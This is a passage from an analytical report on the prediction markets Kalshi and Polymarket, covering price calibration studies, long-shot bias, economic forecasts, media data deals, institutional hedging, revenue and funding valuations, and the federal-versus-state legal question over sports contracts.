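Le's study of trades up to the end of 2025 has the most detailed calibration results for the two companies. Le estimated a slope for each combination of subject and time before settlement. The slope is the power to which the odds implied by the price must be raised to match the actual odds. A slope of 1 means prices are perfectly calibrated, a slope above 1 means they are too close to 50 cents, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

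The table converts a 70-cent price on Kalshi into a probability using Le's slopes. The conversion leaves out any general tilt towards Yes or No, which Le estimates separately. The average gap is the difference between prices and outcome rates across ten price bands, weighted by contracts traded.

| Subject | 12–24 hours before | 2–7 days before | Over a month before | Average gap | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
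| Politics | 78% | 83% | 81% | 11.7 points | 0.119 |
| Sports | 71% | 71% | 81% | 0.8 points | 0.185 |
| Crypto | 70% | 72% | 76% | 0.7 points | 0.174 |
| Finance | 70% | 71% | 73% | 1.6 points | 0.156 |
| Weather | 68% | 73% | 76% | 1.6 points | 0.172 |
| Entertainment | 68% | 71% | 69% | 2.2 points | 0.160 |

Politics has the worst calibration in the table and the best Brier score. Political prices separated likely winners from likely losers very well, but they were too close to 50% for both. By Le's breakdown of the Brier score, correcting this would lower it from 0.119 to 0.095. Sports prices were close to the true frequencies, but their Brier score is higher because many games are hard to predict.

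Polymarket's international exchange had a similar pattern. Its average slope was 1.06 in both sports and crypto but 1.45 in politics, where a price of 70 cents implies a probability of about 77%. These averages cover different questions than Kalshi's, so they don't show that Polymarket is better calibrated in politics.

Fees don't explain why prices are better calibrated in some subjects than in others. Le applied Kalshi's fee formula to each trade and found an average fee of 1.18 cents per contract in politics and 1.33 cents in sports, although sports prices were far better calibrated. Polymarket's exchange charged no fees throughout the period, and its political prices were still overcautious.

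In Kalshi's political markets, larger trades took place at less accurate prices, with a slope of 1.74 for trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for single contracts. Le suggests that strong, opposing political convictions may hold prices near the middle, but that can't be tested with the data. On Polymarket, the difference was no longer clear once Le allowed for many trades belonging to the same market.

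The political figures are also less certain than the millions of trades suggest, because those on Kalshi cover only about 850 events and all trades on the same election depend on one result. Allowing for this makes Le's margins of error about 50 times as wide and shows that roughly half of the variation in slopes is noise. Politics still stands out, and most types of political contract show the pattern, including those on governors and the mayor of New York. But converting every 70-cent political price to an 83% probability would be overconfident, especially since so much of Kalshi's political trading was on one election that the favourite won.

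### Long shots and their buyers

Bürgi and colleagues studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, using closing prices and, where available, prices from up to ten days earlier. They left out contracts with less than $1,000 of trading. Buyers who paid 10 cents or less lost more than 60% of their money after fees, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

Those losses come from small pricing errors. If a 5-cent contract pays out 3% of the time, the forecast is off by only 2 percentage points, but buyers lose 40% of their stakes on average. By the study's fitted line, a 90-cent Yes contract paid out a little over 91% of the time. The favourite-longshot bias therefore matters much more to people who buy long shots than to people who read the prices as forecasts.

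With every contract weighted equally, takers lost 31% on average and makers lost 10%. Makers who bought at 50 cents or more earned 2.6%. Bürgi and colleagues reproduce these patterns with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small chances. The bias was weaker in the first four months of 2025 than in 2024.

Le found the largest errors in politics, but Bürgi and colleagues estimated only a small bias there, and it was not statistically significant. The most likely reason is that Bürgi and colleagues counted each contract at most once a day, while Le's main figures give more weight to heavily traded contracts, so the 2024 presidential election counts for much more. Also, about two-thirds of the prices in Bürgi and colleagues' study were at 10 cents or below or at 90 cents or above, while Le left out prices below 5 cents and above 95 cents.

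Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe examined 588 million trades on Polymarket's international exchange up to March 2026. Whether purchases below 10 cents gained or lost money depended on the weighting. They lost 19.3% when every dollar counted equally, though that loss is not statistically distinguishable from zero. They lost 6.3% when every market counted equally, and gained 4.1% when the researchers combined related markets, such as those on all the candidates in one election, and weighted each event equally.

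Long shots lost money in politics and crypto but made money in sports. Purchases at 90 cents or more earned 0.83 cents per dollar spent. The losses on long shots don't come from a few especially bad bettors. The tenth of accounts most inclined to buy long shots made 27% of the following month's cheap purchases and had about the same returns as everyone else.

Kalshi's 60% loss and Polymarket's 6% loss were measured differently, so the gap between them doesn't show that Polymarket has less bias. The Kalshi figure includes fees and relies heavily on last trades before closing, while the Polymarket figure excludes fees and covers purchases at any time.

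### Inflation, unemployment and interest rates

Kalshi lists several contracts on the same economic figure, and their prices together give probabilities for a range of outcomes. If "inflation above 0.2%" trades at 60 cents and "above 0.3%" at 32 cents, the implied chance of a reading of exactly 0.3% is 28%, because the statistic is reported to one decimal place. Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026), in *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, used such prices to calculate a mean, a median and a most likely value for each release since 2022.

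On the day of release, Kalshi's median forecast for headline consumer price inflation was off by an average of 0.063 percentage points, compared with 0.081 for the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of economists. The improvement is statistically significant only at the loose 10% level. For core inflation, which excludes food and energy, Kalshi's three measures were off by 0.070 to 0.080 points, compared with 0.070 for the survey. Kalshi's errors on unemployment were also nearly the same as the survey's.

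The day before each Federal Reserve meeting, the interest rate outcome that Kalshi's prices implied was most likely was always right, while fed funds futures, the usual market measure, had a small average error. Much of Kalshi's advantage depends on the September 2024 meeting, according to Katz, quoted by Fortune (2026). The Fed cut by half a percentage point, which Kalshi's prices implied was more likely than a quarter-point cut, while other forecasters were divided. At 150 days before a meeting, Kalshi's errors were about the same as those in the New York Fed's survey of professional forecasters.

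Kalshi's prices were fairly well calibrated, but low inflation and low unemployment occurred slightly more often than the prices implied. Diercks and colleagues suggest that traders may pay extra for contracts that pay out in bad times, as people do for insurance. Kalshi's clearest advantage over the surveys is that its prices update continuously and cover the whole range of outcomes. The study didn't test Polymarket.

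### Scores published by the companies

In August 2026, Kalshi published its own study of about 2.24 million settled markets, from its launch to mid-2026. *Kalshi banks on its predictions' accuracy* (Hoffman, 2026) reports a Brier score of 0.02 just before closing and about 0.09 three months earlier. Hoffman describes the three-month score as on par with "superforecasters", people with a proven record of forecasting well, and better than leading AI models.

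That comparison isn't fair, even with a sample that size, because the score depends on the questions. Perfectly calibrated 2-cent contracts would score 0.02, while perfectly calibrated 10-cent contracts would score 0.09. Kalshi often lists many unlikely outcomes for a single event, which lowers its average score. The three-month score also covers a different set of events, because it can include only markets that were open three months ahead. A fair comparison with superforecasters would need forecasts from both on the same questions, made on the same dates.

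In Kalshi's study, prices were most accurate for elections and economic indicators, and less accurate for sports and "mentions" markets. Sports prices can still be reliable despite a worse Brier score, as Le's calibration results show.

Kalshi launched a research arm in December 2025. It said it would give academics access to internal data, and at the same time released its own comparison of its inflation forecasts with Wall Street's (Kalshi, 2025). Kalshi also supplied the trader records for Crane and Strumpf's study. Researchers could not do such work without this access, but the company decides which records to release.

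Rival forecasting sites publish favourable scores too. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) reports an average calibration error below 1 point across 1,141 markets over 12 years on Hypermind, a much smaller site. The questions again differ, so the evidence does not establish that the sites are "at par". The result does suggest that a forecasting market can be well calibrated with only about a million trades in its history.

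### Does more trading make prices more accurate?

Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026) states a common view that both theory and practice show markets become more accurate with more bettors. Kalshi's poor results in the House districts fit that view, as does PredictIt's national score, which was worse than the other markets'. PredictIt limited each trader to $850 per contract, so well-informed people couldn't bet much against a wrong price.

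Above a fairly low level, extra trading volume seems to improve accuracy little. Bürgi and colleagues divided closing prices into five groups by total volume and found the favourite-longshot bias in all of them. Their fitted lines imply that a 5-cent contract paid out about 2.8% of the time in the least traded group and 3.5% in the most traded, an improvement of less than one percentage point. Average volume ranged from about $1,200 per contract in the lowest tenth of the sample to $526,000 in the highest.

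Similarly, in the 2024 election, Polymarket's exchange traded 15 times as much as Kalshi in October, yet the two were almost equally accurate across the states and in the Senate races. These comparisons can't establish how volume affects accuracy, because people trade most on questions that are famous and uncertain. An experiment that added money to randomly chosen markets would provide better evidence.

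The kind of trader may matter more than the amount of trading. Kalshi's election traders in 2024 were 86% male and half were under 30, but Crane and Strumpf found little sign that this distorted prices. People who made only one trade put 73% of their money on Harris. On average, they paid prices that implied a 44% chance of winning, and they won 27.5% of the time. Traders with more than 5,000 trades supplied 79% of the volume. They paid prices that implied a 52% chance, and they won 51% of the time.

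Because most of these heavy traders bought both sides, their profit or loss depended less on who won the election. Crane and Strumpf looked at traders with more than 100 trades, weighted by money, and found no link between the politics of a trader's home area and the side they took. A large crowd of casual bettors doesn't produce an accurate price by itself, but casual bettors can help indirectly, because the money they lose gives professionals a reason to keep prices accurate.

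### Manipulation and inside information

The most famous suspected manipulation turned out to be a genuine bet. In the autumn of 2024, a French trader known as Théo used several Polymarket accounts to bet on a Republican victory. DL News puts his bets at $42 million and says he held more than 20% of the shares on a Trump win at one point. Sethi suggested that the high Trump price probably reflected manipulation, but withdrew it two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known.

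Théo may still have moved the price. Over the last month, Trump traded 2.4 points higher on Polymarket than on Kalshi, and 1 to 2 points higher than on Betfair and at bookmakers. Crane and Strumpf don't estimate how much of that gap he caused. If traders elsewhere followed Polymarket, he could also have raised the other prices, and the gap would understate his effect.

Diercks and colleagues cite earlier research which found that prediction markets can forecast reliably even when someone tries to manipulate them. A manipulator has to buy at bad prices, so other traders can profit by pushing the price back. This protection is weakest in markets that few people watch. Kalshi's 24 House contracts attracted less than $10,000 each on average, so a false price there would have been cheap to create and might have lasted until election day.

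Inside information should bring prices closer to the outcome. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett, 2026) uses 41.6 million Kalshi trades to measure how much informed traders move prices. They moved prices more in "single-name" markets than in broad-based ones. Yet spreads in single-name markets were only modestly wider, and makers there earned twice as much per contract. Makers covered their losses to informed traders with profits from other traders, who bought too many Yes contracts in markets that mostly ended in No.

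Bartlett's method can't distinguish insiders from people who did better research, since both move prices the same way. It also doesn't measure how much the informed trades improved the forecasts, or how early they did so. A government employee who bets minutes before an announcement improves the closing price, and so the exchange's accuracy score, but gives almost no warning to anyone who relied on the price the day before.

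## Who uses the prices as forecasts, and who pays for them

Anyone can read Kalshi's and Polymarket's prices for free, and Kalshi says about three-quarters of its users only read them. Both companies earn their money from people who trade, and neither has reported any revenue from people who want the forecasts.

### Why readers don't pay

A price on a public web page is close to what economists call a public good. One person can read it without stopping others from reading it, and the exchange can't easily charge for it.

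Suppose 10,000 firms would each gain $100 from a good forecast of whether a port will close next month. The forecast is worth $1 million to them in total, but they can look it up for free. If people trade 200,000 contracts on the question at about 50 cents, Kalshi earns $3,500 in taker fees. Kalshi has to weigh that $3,500, rather than the $1 million, against the cost of writing the rules, checking the outcome and attracting makers.

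An exchange that earns fees on trades has a reason to favour questions that people enjoy betting on. In 2024, Kalshi's customers put $236,000 into contracts on 24 House districts. At Kalshi's usual fee for a 50-cent contract, that would bring in about $8,000, or $340 per district. Kalshi earned $18.2 million on one football Saturday in September 2026. More trading might have made Kalshi's prices more accurate in those House districts, where a free poll-based model was more accurate than the prices.

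Sports fees let Kalshi list such questions anyway, and an unusual market can attract press coverage. But a question produces a useful forecast only if people trade on it. Someone may have to pay market makers to keep orders in the book for an obscure question, and an exchange would earn more fees by spending that money on basketball.

### Where the prices appear

News organisations are the most visible users. CNN became Kalshi's first major news partner in December 2025, according to Axios' *CNN strikes prediction data partnership with Kalshi* (2025). Two days later, Kalshi (2025) announced a similar deal with the financial news channel CNBC, and it has since announced one with Fox. Yahoo Finance has an exclusive deal with Polymarket, while Google Finance shows both companies' prices, according to Coinspeaker's *Kalshi Becomes CNN’s Prediction Market Partner as Polymarket Relaunches in the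 US*.

Professional investors can get the prices through data companies. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange and is a large investor in Polymarket, distributes Polymarket's data. Tradeweb, which runs electronic bond markets, and the data firm BMLL distribute Kalshi's data, according to Traders Magazine's *BMLL, Kalshi Expand Access to Prediction Market Data* (2026).

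| User or distributor | Exchange | Where the prices appear | Known terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Kalshi | television segments, on-screen ticker, website | exclusive; CNN pays no licence fee |
| CNBC | Kalshi | television, website, subscription services | exclusive for several years; CNBC earns money for new Kalshi customers and owns a minority stake |
| Fox | Kalshi | Fox News, Fox Business, Fox Weather, Fox One | – |
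| Yahoo Finance | Polymarket | website | exclusive |
| Google Finance | both | website | – |
| ICE | Polymarket | data feeds for professional investors | exclusive for institutional capital markets |
| Tradeweb | Kalshi | pricing tools and trading software | Tradeweb owns a minority stake |
| BMLL | Kalshi | data for research teams and hedge funds | – |

Central bank researchers use the prices too. The Federal Reserve Board published Diercks, Katz and Wright's study of Kalshi's economic markets as a working paper, but that isn't evidence that officials consult Kalshi when they set interest rates.

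### Television deals as advertising

In most of its television deals, Kalshi pays the network, whereas data suppliers normally charge their users. Legum's *How Kalshi infects the news* cites reports in The Wrap and The New Yorker that Kalshi pays CNN to feature its odds. The Wrap also reported direct payments to CNBC. Neither Kalshi nor the networks have disclosed the amounts.

Popular Information's *Kalshi, CNBC, and CNN respond* argues that because any journalist can already use Kalshi's data, its payments for coverage make sense only if they secure more coverage than the networks would otherwise give. That argument is hard to dispute. CNN has no financial relationship with most of the pollsters it reports on and can report a poll from any of them, but its Kalshi deal bars it from quoting Polymarket, where people trade far more on politics.

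CNBC earns money for each new customer it sends to Kalshi, and its stake is worth more if Kalshi grows. Some of its coverage discloses "a commercial relationship that includes customer acquisition and a minority investment". Legum found at least 22 cases between December 2025 and early July 2026 in which CNBC wrote about Kalshi without that disclosure. For example, a May article on Elon Musk's wealth included it, but a June article on whether SpaceX would reach Mars did not. CNBC replied that it discloses such ties when they are "directly relevant to the story", and Kalshi said that viewers can judge the odds for themselves.

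All of this affects which prices reach viewers and how presenters describe them, though it doesn't make a price wrong. On 7 January 2026, CNN's chief data analyst, Harry Enten, discussed a Kalshi market that put the chance of President Trump acquiring part of Greenland at 43%. His co-host said this meant "a lot of people made bets". Kalshi's trade records show that between 3 and 5 January, the price rose from 30% to 39% on only $24,000 of Yes purchases, and briefly reached 60% on the 4th.

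Anyone willing to risk a few tens of thousands of dollars could therefore have moved a number that a national network presented as the judgement of a crowd. CNN says it uses the odds alongside polls and other sources, and that the deal doesn't affect its editorial independence. A presenter could avoid most of the problem by giving the amount traded along with the price, as pollsters give a sample size.

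### Selling the data to investors

ICE launched its Polymarket service on 11 February (ICE, 2026). Customers receive Polymarket's prices in near real time, along with past prices for testing trading strategies. ICE also links each question to the companies or securities it might affect. The prices remain public, so investors are paying for the convenience of a standard format.

The asset manager Franklin Templeton told Chernikova that it doesn't trade event contracts but uses their prices in its investment research. In a January 2026 survey by Crisil Coalition Greenwich, cited by Chepkova, nearly three-quarters of 53 specialists in how American markets work expected the data to have tangible value for institutions within one to two years. This is a small group's prediction about demand, and it doesn't show how much anyone would pay.

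According to Chepkova, neither company discloses how much revenue the data agreements produce or what share the exchanges receive. Kalshi intends to charge for its data, and Risk.net's *Main Street to Wall Street* describes it as in the business of making money from that data. But for now, the claim that either company is a forecasting business rests on trading fees and statements of intent.

### What institutions do on Kalshi

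Unlike someone who only uses the prices as forecasts, a company that wants to hedge has to buy the contracts. If companies used event contracts to protect themselves against losses, the exchanges would have paying customers for the questions that matter outside sports. When Kalshi raised money in May 2026, it said that institutions were increasingly hedging this way and that their trading had grown 800% in six months.

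Kalshi had 500 institutional clients as of September, and they accounted for 25% of its volume excluding market makers, according to a CNBC report cited in HedgeCo.Net's *Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion Valuation* (2026). Kalshi later told Chernikova that 822 institutional accounts had traded, up from 312 in April. One institution can hold several accounts, so the two counts may well be consistent. Institutional accounts traded $26.3 billion in October, about 27% of Kalshi's volume, up from $623 million, or 4%, in April.

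Almost all of the trading comes from the 242 of these 822 accounts that trade more than $1 million a month. The other 580 can have added at most $580 million, so the 242 must account for about 98% of the total, or more than $100 million each on average.

The economist Eric Zitzewitz, who studies prediction markets, told Chernikova that institutions on these exchanges fall into three groups:

- Market makers, who post orders on both sides and mostly try to keep their positions balanced.
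- Firms that take the other side of customers' combos when asked for a quote.
- Firms that trade on single events to profit from small traders' mistakes, such as overpaying for long shots.

None of the three is hedging. Kalshi says its figures exclude market makers and designated liquidity providers, but a fund that quotes prices on combos without that designation might still count as an ordinary institution. Zitzewitz thinks combos are behind most of the growth.

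The trading records also suggest that hedging is only a small part of the $26.3 billion in institutional volume. Finance and economics contracts make up less than 1% of Kalshi's volume, or under $1 billion a month. Even if an institution had been on one side of every such trade, those trades would account for less than 4% of institutional volume. Some firms may hedge with contracts on politics or the weather, and a few businesses have financial exposure to sports results, but these hedges are unlikely to add much.

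Speculation can still improve a forecast. A fund that sells overpriced long shots moves their prices closer to the true probabilities. Some hedge funds are testing event contracts with small teams, and AQR Capital Management told Chernikova that it was exploring whether its models suit these markets. But if most of the funds' money goes into combos, it does little for forecasts of inflation or elections.

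### A worked hedge

In April 2026, the environmental hedge fund Fathom Energy hedged with a Kalshi contract tied to a California auction of carbon allowances, the permits that companies there need for their emissions. The broker Greenlight Commodities arranged the deal, and the large trading firm Jump Trading took the other side. The terms aren't public, so the numbers below are invented.

Suppose a firm will lose $1 million if the auction price falls below a certain level, and the chance of that is 20%. The loss would also force it to take an emergency loan costing another $100,000. The firm can buy 1 million Yes contracts on the price falling below that level at 20 cents each, for $200,000. Kalshi's fee is 0.07 × 1,000,000 × 0.2 × 0.8, or $11,200.

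| | Price falls below the level | Price stays above it | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hedge | –$1,100,000 | $0 | –$220,000 |
| With the hedge | –$211,200 | –$211,200 | –$211,200 |

With the hedge, the firm knows its cost in advance and is $8,800 better off on average. That gain comes entirely from avoiding the emergency loan. If the firm did not risk needing the loan, the hedge would cost it $11,200 on average, and it would have to decide whether certainty was worth that much.

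The gain disappears if the firm's own order raises the price to 21 cents per contract, because the hedge then costs about $221,600, slightly more than the average loss without it. Large hedgers therefore need either a deep order book or a privately negotiated block trade like Fathom's.

Event contracts are suited to hedging losses that arrive all at once when a threshold is crossed. John Conlon, a director at Greenlight, calls them the most "surgical" hedge for such risks. A futures contract on allowances would fit better if the firm's loss grew with every dollar the allowance price fell, because the event contract pays the same $1 whether the price misses the level by a cent or by ten dollars.

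Conlon says every trade Greenlight has brokered on Kalshi was a genuine hedge. But he had only about five active trading parties, and their trades were typically worth $100,000 to $250,000. A hundred trades of $250,000 in a month would come to $25 million, or 0.1% of October's institutional volume. Greenlight had first pitched the idea to its power and gas clients, expecting them to try a small trade on weekly gas storage figures, but none did.

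### Why large investors hold back

Thin order books are the main obstacle to institutional use. Risk.net's *Liquidity on Kalshi, Polymarket ‘too thin’ for institutional use* found that trades in financial and economic contracts moved prices a lot. One market expert told Matthews, Sen and colleagues that no hedge fund would send orders to a venue with less than $10 million in daily volume. Kalshi's finance and economics contracts together trade up to about $30 million a day, which may meet that threshold, but the volume is spread over many separate questions.

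Some institutions trade event contracts privately instead of on public exchanges. *Big investors turn to off-exchange prediction markets* (St. Clair, 2026) reports that investors trade millions of contracts a month this way, in deals of up to $10 million. Valued at $1 per contract, this volume is tiny next to Kalshi's, but it could still matter for forecasts on specialised questions, because a well-informed fund that trades privately doesn't move the public price.

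Kalshi is trying to attract hedge funds and other big investors. Bloomberg Law's *Clear Street Signs Up to Kalshi in Prediction Markets Push* (2026) reports that Clear Street, a broker to hedge funds, is giving its clients access to the exchange. In October, Kalshi began listing contracts on industry-wide card spending, shop sales and app downloads, according to Tupikova's *Kalshi Launches Sector KPI Markets Settled on Carbon Arc Data* (2026). The Information's *How Kalshi Is Spinning Up New Markets for Big Investors* describes other contracts Kalshi is developing for funds and companies that want to protect themselves against losses.

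More hedging wouldn't necessarily make the prices more accurate. The firm in the example would still gain from its hedge at a price slightly above the true probability of 20%. If many firms want protection against the same event, they can push the contract's price above the event's probability, unless enough speculators are willing to sell.

### How big the non-sports business is

Kalshi said in October 2026 that annualised revenue from its non-sports markets had passed $1 billion, according to 董's *估值半年翻倍！Kalshi完成10亿美元融资，最新估值400亿美元*. That is about a fifth of the $5 billion Sacra estimates for the whole company. The share was also at most a fifth in the first quarter, so the non-sports business appears to have grown roughly in line with sports.

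Combos could make up most of the $1 billion if Kalshi counts them as non-sports, as it may have done when it put the sports share of its volume at 70%. Their components are almost all sports bets, and during the World Cup they brought in fees at a rate of nearly $700 million a year.

Trading records give a rough breakdown of Kalshi's non-sports revenue by subject. Finance and economics bring in at most about $160 million a year, based on their 1% share of October's volume and the 1.33% of face value that Kalshi earned on ordinary contracts during the World Cup. That includes bets on share indices, so questions like inflation and unemployment bring in less. By Pew Research Center's count, non-sports contracts made up 20% of Kalshi's volume between July 2024 and April 2026, including 4 percentage points from politics and 7 from crypto. At those proportions, $1 billion of non-sports revenue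 would include $200 million from politics and $350 million from crypto. The rest would come from subjects such as weather, culture and what people will say in speeches.

Politics, finance and economics together might bring in $360 million a year, or about 7% of Kalshi's revenue. This is a guess based on volume shares, some of which are two years old. That would still be a substantial business on its own, far larger than PredictIt.

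About 30% of event-contract trading at Robinhood in the third quarter was outside sports, which earned the broker about $52 million at roughly 1 cent per contract. The published share combines elections and economic data with bets on crypto and other prices, so we can't tell from it how much Robinhood earns from forecasts of public interest. Robinhood's revenue from trading cryptocurrencies themselves fell 55% from a year earlier, to $120 million, according to EconoTimes' *Robinhood Event Contracts Reach 16.4 Billion as Crypto Volume Falls* (2026). Some of its customers may have switched from speculating on cryptocurrencies to speculating on event contracts.

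### Free markets on war

Polymarket gives up revenue on one group of questions of obvious public interest by letting people trade on geopolitics and world events for free on both its exchanges. Its international exchange handled $9 billion of trading in April 2026. If a third of that was political and half of the political trading was about geopolitics, the 0.04 rate it then charged on other political markets would have brought in roughly $10 million that month. Since 20 November, it has charged 0.01 on most political markets other than elections, so at that rate the waiver now gives up about a quarter as much revenue per dollar traded.

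The waiver subsidizes forecasting in that traders can profit from correcting smaller errors, but it doesn't pay anyone to do research. Makers also get no rebate, because Polymarket funds rebates from taker fees, which it doesn't charge in these markets. Polymarket may benefit if people who come to bet on a war go on to trade in markets with fees.

Many people object to any betting on war. Penn State's news literacy programme points to a Kalshi market that let people profit from mass starvation, and argues that such markets become harder to defend when news channels promote them. Defenders can reply that grain traders and insurers also make money from disasters, and that a good forecast might help people escape danger. That reply depends on someone acting on the forecast, and the documented users are mostly broadcasters and investors.

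Inside information is a more practical problem. Someone who knows about a military operation can profit by betting on it, as US prosecutors say an army sergeant did before the capture of Nicolás Maduro. The bet makes the price more accurate. The public would want an early, accurate forecast on most questions, but a forecast of a secret operation may warn the target and could get soldiers killed.

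Both objections are about what traders gain, so Polymarket's fee waiver doesn't address them. Since 2010, US law has allowed the CFTC to bar the exchanges it supervises from listing contracts on war, terrorism or assassination if it finds them contrary to the public interest.

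## What investors paid, and what the valuations assume

On 29 October 2026, Kalshi announced that it had raised $1 billion at a $40 billion valuation, up from $2 billion in June 2025. Polymarket was raising $1 billion at about half Kalshi's valuation. Neither company is known to be profitable, so these valuations depend on investors' expectations, above all about whether American courts will let them keep offering bets on sports.

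### The funding rounds

In October 2025 Kalshi announced a round at a $5 billion valuation and mentioned its June round. Cooley, the law firm that advised Kalshi, gave the terms of the next round in *Kalshi Announces $1 Billion Series E* (2025). Polymarket has published less. Primack (2025), in *Scoop*, reported an investment of "double-digit millions" by the venture firm 1789 Capital in August 2025, and 中财网's *预测市场热度高涨 Polymarket估值飙至210亿美元* (2026) names two investors in an April 2026 round.

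| Date | Company | Amount raised | Valuation | Lead or named investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Kalshi | – | $2 billion | – |
| August 2025 | Polymarket | tens of millions | – | 1789 Capital |
| October 2025 | Polymarket | up to $2 billion | about $9 billion | Intercontinental Exchange (ICE) |
| October 2025 | Kalshi | $300 million | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Sequoia |
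| December 2025 | Kalshi | $1 billion | $11 billion | Paradigm |
| April 2026 | Polymarket | – | $15 billion | D.E. Shaw, G Squared |
| May 2026 | Kalshi | $1 billion | $22 billion | Coatue |
| August 2026 (not closed) | Polymarket | $1 billion planned | $21 billion | 1789 Capital |
| 29 October 2026 | Kalshi | $1 billion | $40 billion | Wellington, Sequoia |
| November 2026 (talks only) | Kalshi | – | $65 billion | – |

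Polymarket's $21 billion valuation is only proposed. 1789 Capital was to put in $300 million, according to Dina's *Trump Jr's fund 1789 Capital leads a $1bn round valuing Polymarket* (2026). HedgeCo.Net's *1789 Capital Is Leading a ~$1 Billion Polymarket Round* (2026) stressed in early September that the money was planned but not yet raised, and 董 still described the round as under way on 30 October. The last completed round on record valued the company at $15 billion.

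ICE, Polymarket's largest shareholder, held about 22% of the company in July 2026. 鲍 values that stake at $1.6 billion in *特朗普之子参股基金入股Polymarket，“预测市场巨头”估值达210亿美元*. But at a $15 billion valuation, 22% would be worth $3.3 billion, so $1.6 billion is more likely what ICE paid for its shares than what they were worth by then.

### What a post-money valuation measures

A post-money valuation is the price of one new share multiplied by the number of shares that exist after the round. The October investors bought 2.5% of Kalshi for $1 billion, which values the whole company at $40 billion. Nobody offered to buy the other 97.5% at that price. The valuation reflects the view of a few investors who wanted to buy, and people who think Kalshi is overpriced have no easy way to bet against it.

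The valuation also depends on the terms of the shares. Investors in private companies usually get preferred shares, which pay them back before ordinary shareholders receive anything. If a buyer later took over Kalshi for $20 billion, a 2.5% stake would be worth $500 million, but investors with a right to their $1 billion back would lose nothing. A share with that right is worth more than an ordinary share, so applying its price to every share overstates what the company is worth. Kalshi hasn't published the terms of its October shares.

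### Price against revenue

Dividing a valuation by annualised revenue gives a multiple, which allows a rough comparison between companies of different sizes. The multiple depends heavily on which month's revenue is annualised.

| Valuation | Annualised revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, $11 billion (December 2025) | $748 million (December 2025) | 15 |
| Kalshi, $22 billion (May 2026) | $2 billion (May 2026) | 11 |
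| Kalshi, $40 billion (October 2026) | $4 billion (July 2026) | 10 |
| Kalshi, $40 billion (October 2026) | $5 billion (end of October 2026) | 8 |
| Kalshi, $65 billion (talks, November 2026) | $5 billion (end of October 2026) | 13 |
| Polymarket, $15 billion (April 2026) | $375 million (May 2026) | 40 |
| Polymarket, $21 billion (August 2026) | $1 billion (June 2026) | 21 |
| Polymarket, $21 billion (August 2026) | $1.8 billion (November 2026) | 12 |

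The multiples of 10 and 12 that people might quote for the two companies therefore pair prices and revenues from different months. Investors who agreed to Polymarket's price in August didn't know its November revenue. Kalshi's price also dates back to at least June, when the Financial Times reported, according to 龙, that the company was exploring a round at $40 billion. Its annualised revenue was then a little over $2 billion, so the multiple was about 20. The multiple has since more than halved because revenue grew and the price didn't change.

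Kalshi's valuation has followed its revenue much more closely than its trading volume. In its May announcement, Kalshi put its annualised volume at $178 billion. By October it was more than $1 trillion, according to *Kalshi Raised $1 Billion at a $40 Billion Valuation*. Investors valued Kalshi at about 12 cents per dollar of annual volume in May and 4 cents or less in October. The lower ratio is sensible given the growth of long-shot combos.

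By 董's figures, the listed companies Coinbase and Robinhood were worth about $43 billion and $82 billion at the end of October. That was about 6 times Coinbase's 2025 revenue of roughly $7.2 billion and 18 times Robinhood's $4.5 billion. Kalshi's October valuation was about 150 times its 2025 fees of $263.5 million. Because Kalshi grew elevenfold in a year, no single period allows a fair comparison with companies that grew more slowly.

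Sports betting companies are much cheaper relative to revenue than exchanges. In early 2026, investors valued DraftKings at roughly two to three times its 2025 revenue, and the exchange operators ICE and CME Group at roughly 10 and 15 times theirs. DraftKings' shares have since fallen sharply, so these figures are only a guide. Sportsbooks pay state gambling taxes and lose money when favourites win. An exchange avoids both, at least while courts treat it as an exchange. Kalshi's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of running the service, is about 90%, according to 金融界's *IPO前再融一轮！传Kalshi再启私募融资，估值冲至650亿美元* (2026). That figure excludes marketing, Kalshi's biggest expense.

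### PitchBook's model

PitchBook analyst Franco Granda published the most detailed public valuation of Kalshi, a 46-page study, in September 2026. Its base case values the company at $30.4 billion, based on the adjusted earnings Granda expects in 2028. The pessimistic case is $22.8 billion and the optimistic case is $42.1 billion. Roberts reports that the study used Kalshi's trading data, government filings and comparable listed companies, and filled some gaps with estimates.

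A month later, investors paid almost exactly the optimistic-case price. The $65 billion valuation under discussion in November is more than 50% higher than that.

PitchBook's forecast that Kalshi will earn $6.4 billion in revenue in 2030 looks low beside recent figures. If Kalshi's current revenue is taken to be $5 billion a year, it needs to grow by only about 6% a year to reach the forecast. Starting from the roughly $3 billion it was on course to earn in 2026, it would need to grow by about 21% a year. October is a busy month for football, and this one also came just before an election, so the required growth rate is probably between the two.

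The earnings forecast is harder to meet. Granda's $3.7 billion of adjusted earnings in 2030 leaves $2.7 billion for costs, so Kalshi would have to spend a quarter less than its June 2026 pace while increasing its revenue. That is plausible because June's costs included the World Cup campaign, but Kalshi would need competitive pressure to ease enough for it to advertise less.

The study also predicts that partnerships with companies such as Robinhood and the trading firm Susquehanna will strengthen Kalshi's lead. But those two companies own the rival exchange Rothera, and a month after the study came out, Robinhood announced that it would move most of its orders away from Kalshi. Kalshi can probably absorb the loss, but the Robinhood partnership is hard to count as a strength.

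The largest assumption is that Kalshi would be mostly unaffected even if the Supreme Court ruled against its sports contracts. According to Roberts, PitchBook's outlook depends on this. The pessimistic case is only 25% below the base case, but sports brought in 80% of Kalshi's fees in the first quarter of 2026, so $22.8 billion can't be what Kalshi would be worth without its sports business.

### Federal derivatives law or state gambling law

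American states decide what gambling to allow, and Utah allows none. Federal law gives the CFTC exclusive authority over swaps traded on the exchanges it registers. A swap here is roughly a contract whose payout depends on an event with possible economic consequences.

Kalshi can offer contracts on football games in every state, accept customers at 18 and avoid state gambling taxes if those contracts are swaps. If they are sports bets, it needs a licence in each state that grants them and has to withdraw its sports contracts from states that don't.

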